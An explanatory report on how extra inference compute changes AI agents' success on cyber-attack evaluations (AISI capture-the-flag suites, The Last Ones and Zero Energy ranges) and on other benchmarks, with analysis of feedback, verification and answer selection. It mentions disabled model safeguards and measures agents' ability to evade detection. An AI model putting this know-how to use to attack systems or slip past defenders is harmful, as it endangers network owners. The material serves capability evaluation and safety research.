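# Which AI Agent Tasks Improve with More Inference Compute, and Which Are Limited by Something Else

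## What extra inference compute means for an AI agent

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. They get better at breaking into test computer systems when they are allowed to use more computation on each attempt. Extra computation seems to help much less when agents investigate break-ins.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, not the computation used to train it. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or in dollars. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that every doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to success rates on its attack tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress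 on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes similar growth for attacks on whole simulated networks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer doubled one model's spending cap on an investigation exercise, but the model's score rose by less than one percentage point.

Most of the attack tasks are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which the agent must get past a program's defences or break a cipher to obtain a hidden string that proves it succeeded. Investigation is the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and looks into alerts. The team uses telemetry, the records that systems keep of their own activity. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark of SOC investigation, includes records of logins, email, files, processes, network connections and print jobs. The agent has to find out how the records are organised,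 write and revise searches, inspect individual events and connect them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reasons, then replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply requests no tool.

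Each query includes the whole history so far, so the total token count grows much faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth query contains 100,000 tokens, and the hundred queries together use about five million. Budgets in the tens of millions are therefore less extravagant than they sound, especially because providers charge little for text they have already processed. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, gives example prices for such text that are a tenth or a twentieth of the normal rate. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average.

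A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query, including its reply. At 1,000 tokens a step, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 steps. The agent then can't take another step, however large its budget, unless the harness makes room through compaction. In the most common form, which AISI's *Compaction* documents for Inspect, a model writes a summary of the task, its current state, the important discoveries and the next steps. This summary replaces the old turns but not the original instructions. Other versions delete old tool results or drop the oldest messages. By default, Inspect compacts when the prompt reaches 90% of the window. The log keeps the full history, but the model no longer sees it, so the agent loses any detail the summary omits unless it looks that detail up again.

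### What can grow

"More compute" can mean longer reasoning before each action. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, held this at 16,000 reasoning tokens per query and varied the total budget instead. Longer reasoning can only use the information the agent already has. *Context Scaling* (2026) therefore defines "decision-time scaling" as changing the compute spent on a decision while the model and the external evidence stay fixed, which excludes getting better evidence.

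An agent can also take more steps. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where one step is one observation and one action. Tool calls overlap with steps but differ from them, since one reply may request several calls and some calls cost money of their own. In the investigation exercise that Kassianik and colleagues used, searching the logs was free, while buying a web domain's ownership history cost $1.29. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give web-search agents a separate budget for tool calls, because calls limit an agent's access to outside information more directly than tokens do.

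These are all forms of serial scaling, which lengthens a single attempt. Parallel scaling uses the compute for several attempts that each start from scratch and share no information. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a long attempt leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, whereas several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, that is 89%.

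That figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt worked. In a CTF, the flag provides that check. McFadyen and colleagues make the same assumption when they divide one total budget among ten attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On that measure, dividing the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, from 42% to 61%. On the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath, the gain was small (62.5% to 65.3%) and appeared only near the top of the tested budget, because each attempt there needs a lot of compute before it makes progress.

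*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure when an agent should stop and start again. It uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. If an agent makes *n* + *m* independent attempts at a task, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the *n* beats the best of the *m* with odds of *n* to *m*, which is a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*). Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore gains 400 points on any task, provided the scores do not tie. The researchers ran four coding agents on fourteen open-ended problems with continuous scores, using up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens within one session. After the first few compactions they did no better than fresh attempts, and later they did worse. On one packing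 problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355.

### The budget curve

A single score at a single budget hides all of this, so evaluators plot the share of tasks solved against the compute allowed. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for pass-or-fail tasks as follows:

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

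Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* ever succeeded and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first succeeded. An attempt counts as solved at budget *t* if it first succeeded using at most *t* tokens, and the curve *y*(*t*) shows the fraction of all *N* attempts solved at that budget. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of the budget.

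To see whether the curve is still rising where the test stopped, they compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The slope at the cap is the gain in score from the last doubling of the token limit, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to convert it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below one point is described as weak remaining growth. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, each capped at 8 million tokens, and five succeed, after 0.3, 0.9, 2, 3.5 and 6 million tokens. The score is 40% at 4 million tokens and 50% at 8 million, so the slope at the cap is 10/0.30, or about 33 points per tenfold increase. If the last success had come at 3 million tokens, the final score would still be 50%, but the slope would be zero.

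The example also shows how much one late success can affect the slope. AISI's suite has 71 CTFs with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model, so a single success in the second half of the budget produces a slope of 0.9, just under the threshold. The FrontierMath subset has twelve problems and sixty attempts, so one late success produces a slope of 5.5.

The curve cannot fall, because an agent that submits a right answer keeps its credit even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. The published curve therefore probably overstates how well long attempts do on work where nobody confirms the answer along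 the way.

A claim that some kind of task "scales" with compute is about how steeply an agent's score rises with more compute, and even a weak agent's score may rise steeply. On Cybench, a public set of 39 CTFs, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 91.5% within $0.80 per attempt and 94.0% with its full budget. Claude Opus 4.8 gained far more, going from 55.6% to 74.4%, but still finished well behind. If an agent's score is still rising at the budget cap, it is only a lower bound on what the agent could do.

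### Caps before and after a run

Evaluators can set a cap in advance and stop the attempt when it reaches the cap. Inspect can limit time, messages, model replies, tokens or dollars. An attempt that hits a limit still receives a score, though AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". Evaluators can also let the attempt finish and apply a lower cap to the record afterwards. The $0.80 figures above come from this second method. The researchers replayed each finished run and marked it as failed once its spending passed $0.80. Every point on a budget curve to the left of the cap is calculated in the same way.

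Replay compares an attempt with itself, which removes much of the effect of chance, but it cannot show what would have happened after the record ends. DeepSeek v4 Pro ran on Cybench with a cap of $0.75, so its measured gain above $0.80 was bound to be zero, whether or not the model would have improved with more money. Measuring the effect of a larger budget requires running the agent again, as Kassianik and colleagues did on the investigation exercise when they gave DeepSeek v4 Flash first $2.10 and then $4.20 per question. Chance differences between the two runs then affect the comparison.

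Replay also assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the lower cap. This is reasonable here because the researchers did not tell the agents how much money or how many tokens they had. An agent told to finish within eighty cents might have searched less and guessed sooner.

### Why a curve can be flat

An agent may already solve nearly every task in a benchmark, which leaves almost no room for a larger token budget to improve its score. AISI reports success rates near 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

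An agent may also lack an ability that the task requires. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and found that both the oldest and the newest model reached a point where more tokens stopped helping. The newest, Mythos Preview, reached it after completing most of the attack. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached it much earlier in the attack, probably because it could not do what the next steps required, and extra tokens only led to more failed attempts.

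Missing information produces the same pattern. If the answer depends on a record that the agent never retrieved, or that nobody kept, more reasoning won't help. Nor will more text alone, as in *Context Scaling*'s example of a million-token window full of static documentation, which raises the token count but adds little of use. HealthBench may be a case of missing knowledge. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on it, without tools, stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. The researchers say the automatic grader or the harness could also be the cause.

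Finally, the test setup may be the limit. Kassianik and colleagues also limited each run of their investigation exercise to 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached that limit in 8 of 93 runs under the $2.10 cap and in 14 of 93 under the $4.20 cap, so a higher dollar cap would not have let those runs continue. Agents can also leave part of their budget unused. When Liu, Wang and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 searches per question on a hard web-research benchmark, it made about 14 on average before it settled on an answer or gave up. Showing it the remaining budget as it worked raised its accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% under the same cap.

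A solved benchmark is easy to recognise because its plateau is near the maximum score. Other plateaus are harder to explain, and researchers have to read how the failed attempts ended and then change something other than the compute budget. If the curve rises when they lift the message limit or prompt the agent to continue, the setup was limiting the agent. If the agent succeeds when given the missing record, it could reason well enough but had failed to find the evidence.

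## Attack tasks that keep improving with larger budgets

The fullest evidence that agents benefit from larger budgets comes from AISI's private suite of 71 CTFs. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on it, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agent could see from the harness whether it had succeeded, but received no feedback on partial progress.

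All ten models were still improving at the cap, but two late successes among a model's 355 attempts would be enough to count as improvement, so the size of the late gains is more informative. According to AISI, agents solved about 8% of the 71 tasks (five or six) only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with 100 million tokens or more.

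AISI and the security company Irregular first reported this pattern in March 2026. AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens, Irregular raised its own to 1,000 turns, and both compared models released in November 2025 with older ones. Many of the older models plateaued early because they lost track of their progress and recovered badly from mistakes. The November models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

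Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the gains add up over several doublings. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at a little over five points each. At that rate, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds about as many points as going from 2 to 4 million, but uses about twelve times as many extra tokens.

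These budgets are still small in dollar terms. AISI's most expensive attempt cost less than $60, and Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 on average for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. AISI cautions that it could not separate the harness's contribution from the model's, and that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. On the CTFs, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks, more consistently and with fewer output tokens per task. AISI reports that Mythos Preview, given up to 50 million tokens, succeeds on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

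### Why each doubling adds about the same

The simplest explanation is that a larger budget allows more independent tries, so the success rate follows the formula for parallel attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task with *p* = 2%, five tries succeed 10% of the time, 50 tries 64% and 500 tries more than 99.9%. With the budget on a logarithmic axis, the curve for this one task is S-shaped, staying near zero, climbing steeply over about two factors of ten, and then flattening.

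A curve that climbs steadily over a much wider range needs tasks of many difficulties. Suppose a suite has five equal groups of tasks, and the chance of success per try falls by a factor of ten from each group to the next:

| Tries | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
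| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |

Every tenfold increase adds about 20 points, because the budget reaches one more group. Each doubling adds about six.

The same result holds for a smooth spread of difficulties. For small *p*, the chance of success after *k* tries is close to 1 − *e*^(−*pk*). Let ρ be the share of tasks per unit of ln *p*, and suppose it is constant over the relevant range. The average score *S* then changes with the budget as follows:

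$$\frac{dS}{d\ln k} = \rho\int_0^\infty k\,e^{-pk}\,dp = \rho$$

The curve's slope is the density of tasks at each level of difficulty, so AISI's constant gain per doubling depends on its suite as well as on the models. The same agent would produce an S-shaped curve on a suite of equally hard tasks, and any curve must flatten once the budget is large enough to solve the hardest task.

AISI's agents work through a series of ideas within one long attempt and remember at least some of what failed, rather than starting fresh thousands of times. An agent can do better than independent tries if it learns from its mistakes, or worse if it keeps returning to the same failed approach.

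Repeated tries help much less when failures are correlated. Take ten tasks on which an agent averages 2% per try. If the chance is 2% on every task, 50 tries should solve 64% of them. But the same average could come from one task with a 20% chance and nine that the agent cannot solve at all. Fifty tries would then almost certainly solve that one task and no others, for a score of 10%. For a given average, unequal chances can only lower the result, because the chance of failing all *k* tries, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is a convex function of the chance of success per try, *p*. Its average across tasks is therefore at least as high as the value calculated from the average *p*.

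A practical check is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, this figure would stay the same regardless of how many were made. When AISI and Irregular plotted it against the budget for their difficult challenges, it first fell and then rose. Runs with a very small budget end before the agent can finish anything. As the budget grows very large, more of the money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it cannot solve. The success rate can therefore keep rising with the budget while each additional success becomes more expensive.

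### Human time and tokens

Some tasks need a lot of compute because they involve a lot of work. AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On both sets the relationship is a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Because the comparison uses the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, it suggests that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens and that wasteful agents are not the whole explanation. However, the tasks scatter considerably around the line, and the comparison excludes tasks that no agent solved.

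If tokens grow as human time raised to the power 0.7, a task ten times as long needs five times the tokens. With an exponent of 1.0, it needs ten times. AISI's own illustration is much steeper, with thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by about a thousand, while these exponents allow a factor of at most 60. The illustration fits better if human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, so that a task ten times as long needs about 27 times the tokens. Either version explains why a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, but they give quite different forecasts of how many tokens a week-long task would need.

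AISI also measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability. Evaluators estimate the 80% horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

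AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, the same increase lengthened it from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where the trend in horizons for models released over the preceding year is about 60% steeper.

The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful. It is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the other durations are estimates. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview's success on the longest tasks even with the cap is also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of two hours. The two-hour figure may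 come from a trend line through several models rather than from the best model. A larger budget clearly lengthens the horizon, but the factor of seven is a rough estimate.

A sevenfold increase is also less than the usual reading of the power law would suggest. If tokens scale with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, twenty times the tokens should reach tasks 20 to 70 times as long. If human time instead scales with tokens raised to that power, the low end of the range gives a factor of eight, close to AISI's result. The two measures need not agree exactly, because the power law uses the success that took the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate.

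### The Last Ones

A CTF usually tests one or two skills, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The agent starts with access to a small, weakly defended company network and must reach the final objective. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the range, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

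AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau, and increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. These gains required no particular expertise from the operator. Using a better model made a larger difference than increasing the budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, almost six times as many.

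The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but these account for only about 6 of the 14 hours of human work (43%). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which covers a later test on the same range, explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If an agent gains the same number of steps each time its budget doubles, each gain therefore represents more work than the previous one.

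AISI reports that no model completed the whole range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the tested models could do it.

The straight line does not fit all of the newer models. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models with a cap of 100 million tokens and found three still improving. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off early in the attack, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off near its end. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because they measured the slope between 50 and 100 million tokens. A curve can be flat over that range and still be higher at 100 million tokens than at 10 million.

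Mythos Preview plateaued even though it can finish the range, which it did in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Once the average stops rising, extra tokens are evidently not helping the unfinished attempts succeed. Starting a new attempt might work if the problem was specific to that run.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI wanted to test whether a model could discover an attack path by itself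 (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

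*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At least half of its runs would therefore have counted as failures under the 50-million-token cap that AISI used for its CTFs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model did the same job for about 40% of the money, which shows how quickly the price of a given result can fall.

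The test conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled their cyber safeguards, so the released versions would not give the public the same help. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's judgement that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Zorz notes that AISI also turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.

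Other conditions may have made the task harder or easier. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services or real users, so there was less to search but also less to exploit. The models had no internet access. AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. The next version of the range will have separate starting points outside and inside the network.

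### Can a weaker model catch up by spending more?

According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. How much more inference compute a weaker model would need depends on how much inference compute can substitute for a given amount of training compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores in each group at each level of token use, and compared how many tokens the groups needed to reach the same score. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

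The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude comes from one score, 70%, on one benchmark, the science questions of GPQA-diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. The corrected figure is still within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

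The comparison also counts tokens rather than computation, and a smaller model does less computation per token. By a common rule of thumb, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have about a third of the parameters and do about a third as much computation per token, so fourteen times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much computation. This estimate is rough because developers often depart from the rule.

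I wouldn't carry either number over to cyber attacks, because the rate varies a lot between tasks in Ruiloba Portilla's own results. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per additional token as gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a ninth of the compute. But on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, and AISI's results suggest the same.

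A larger budget can help a weaker model match a stronger one only while the weaker model's score is still rising. Once Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off on The Last Ones, no larger budget within the tested range would have let it match Mythos Preview. Extra inference can therefore make up for some missing training, but mainly on tasks that the weaker model can already solve occasionally.

### Trying again when someone is watching

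In all of these tests, the agent loses only tokens when an attempt fails. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built its own ranges partly because CTFs represent defensive monitoring poorly. But AISI says the earlier ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection but had no security team to notice an intrusion and respond, so it could not show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network.

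Defenders could make each step harder and also limit how much a larger budget helps. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Even with an unlimited budget, the chance of success is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* is 2% and there are no defenders, an attacker with enough tries will almost certainly succeed. If the chance of being caught is also 2% per try, success levels off at 50%, and if it is 10%, at about 17%. A larger budget can raise that limit only if the agent uses it to choose tries that are more likely to succeed or less likely to be detected.

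Some evidence suggests that models' ability to avoid detection has improved less than their ability to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. These results compare models, not budgets, so more compute might still improve evasion. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would make it possible to measure how performance changes with budget when defenders are trying to stop the agent.

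## Why feedback decides whether extra compute helps

An agent attacking a test system knows it has succeeded when it obtains the flag. AISI suspects that this is why larger compute budgets help so much on these tasks. It finds the strongest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. It thinks gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

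Stated exactly, the hypothesis has two parts. Extra compute helps when the agent can still produce something better than it already has, and when it can tell that the new version is better. Suppose the agent's current answer is right with probability *r*, and it makes one more attempt. Its accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-r)\,g\,A \;-\; r\,b\,B$$

Here *g* is the chance that the new attempt is right when the current answer is wrong, and *A* is the chance that the agent then switches to it. *b* is the chance that the new attempt is wrong when the current answer is right, and *B* is the chance that the agent then switches to it.

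Suppose an agent's first answer is right 60% of the time, and an extra attempt corrects 10% of wrong answers but replaces 10% of right answers with wrong ones. An agent with perfect judgement about which answer to submit gains four percentage points from the extra attempt, while an agent that always submits its latest answer loses two. If the extra attempt never corrects a wrong answer, good judgement cannot help, because the agent has nothing better to switch to. Agents whose first answers are right more often also need better judgement, since they have more right answers to lose.

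The information for that choice can come from the environment, an outside verdict or the agent itself. The environment responds to the agent's actions, such as when a program crashes, a test fails or a password works. These responses often show what to change, though a program that runs may still be wrong. An outside verdict, given by someone who already knows the answer, settles whether to switch (*A* = 1 and *B* = 0) but gives no hint about what to try next. The agent's own judgement is always available, but the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

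### Six models, with and without verdicts

McFadyen and colleagues varied only whether models received an outside verdict on their answers. They gave three Anthropic and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks outside cyber security. Each model made five attempts per task with verdicts and five without. With verdicts, the harness reported after each submission whether it was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). Without them, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved". In both conditions, the model then received the same invitation to refine its answer or try something substantially different.

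TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of changes to real software projects. The agent could run commands and Python code on these two benchmarks and FrontierMath, but it had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The table shows the models' average gain in points when the budget rose from the usual published level to the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain with verdicts | Gain without | Gain per tenfold increase |
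|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With both conditions pooled, the gains are 11.7 points on FrontierMath, 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.3 on TerminalBench, and 0.3 each on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. These figures are hard to compare because the budget grew more than 600-fold on HealthBench but only by about a third on TerminalBench. The last column therefore divides each pooled gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget. This conversion is rough, especially for TerminalBench, where it extrapolates from a small increase. By this measure, TerminalBench seems to respond to compute almost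 as strongly as FrontierMath, and only SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are flat.

Telling the model whether its answers were correct nearly doubled the gain from extra compute on Humanity's Last Exam but made almost no difference on FrontierMath. This is probably because the agent had Python on FrontierMath. It could test a conjecture on small cases or compute a quantity in two ways, so it could catch many errors without being told. On Humanity's Last Exam, the feedback was the only new information the model received.

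Verdicts also made resubmitting more useful on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 and 12.7. The differences on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench were not statistically significant, although verdicts seem to have saved effort on TerminalBench, where models got 90% of the benefit by the fifth submission with verdicts and by the fourteenth without.

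A user with an open question can't get the 25 points, because nobody is there to judge each answer. Even the 9.3 points are too high, because a run kept its credit for a right answer even if the model later abandoned it, which often happened on HealthBench.

The way the runs ended supports the second half of the hypothesis, that the model needs something new to try. The harness stopped a run when the model had submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam with verdicts, only 4% of runs ran out of tokens, while 46% were stopped because the model kept repeating an answer after being told it was wrong.

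The model may have been right in some of those runs. The automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, rejected 12% of the correct answers in a sample that McFadyen and colleagues rechecked with two stronger models, and nearly all of its mistakes came from three of the twenty questions. The stopping rule also leaves some doubt about the flat curves. Every HealthBench run without verdicts ended because the model repeated itself, so none used its full 10 million tokens, and a harness that pushed the model harder to try new approaches might have produced better results.

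### Choosing one answer

Parallel attempts also need feedback to show which one succeeded. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts and counted a success in any of them, the HealthBench score rose from 50% to 78%, TerminalBench from 66% to 72% and SWE-Bench Pro from 67% to 70%. This measure, called coverage, suits an attacker, who can see which attempt worked, but a patient or a software customer receives a single answer that someone has to choose from the ten.

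Making more attempts doesn't help if the agent then picks one at random, because that pick is no more likely to be right than a single attempt. A majority vote is better, but only if the right answer is also the most common one. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. Ten attempts will usually include a right answer, but the vote tends to pick the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely.

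*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that the model solved many of the problems only rarely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used those published samples to compare majority voting with coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. For a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage on the MATH benchmark reaches 98%, while majority voting stays near 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) finds that a vote settles within a few dozen draws. After that, extra draws either use compute without changing the result or make a wrong answer win more reliably.

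Extra compute can also help choose among attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a model score each attempt, and improves the choice by using a finer scale, scoring repeatedly and splitting the judgement into separate criteria. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

Long agent runs are harder to judge than short answers. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines scores from the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* dataset for 180 TerminalBench runs, on 36 tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The median score gap between successful and failed runs was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. A small gap can still rank the right run first, but a little noise can change the order. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which gives agents one retry after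 a failed attempt, likewise concludes that the room for improvement is in selecting attempts rather than generating them.

### When the checker makes mistakes

An agent with a checker can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. This works without limit only if the checker never accepts a wrong one. Suppose 2% of an agent's candidates are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers are right.

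Iyengar gives the exact formula for any number of tries. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, τ the share of right ones that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the agent makes *N* candidates and submits a random one from those accepted, it submits a right answer with probability

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

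The fraction in front is the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. More tries raise only the bracket. For the example above, the formula gives:

| Tries | At least one is right | Agent submits a right answer | Agent submits a wrong answer | Agent submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
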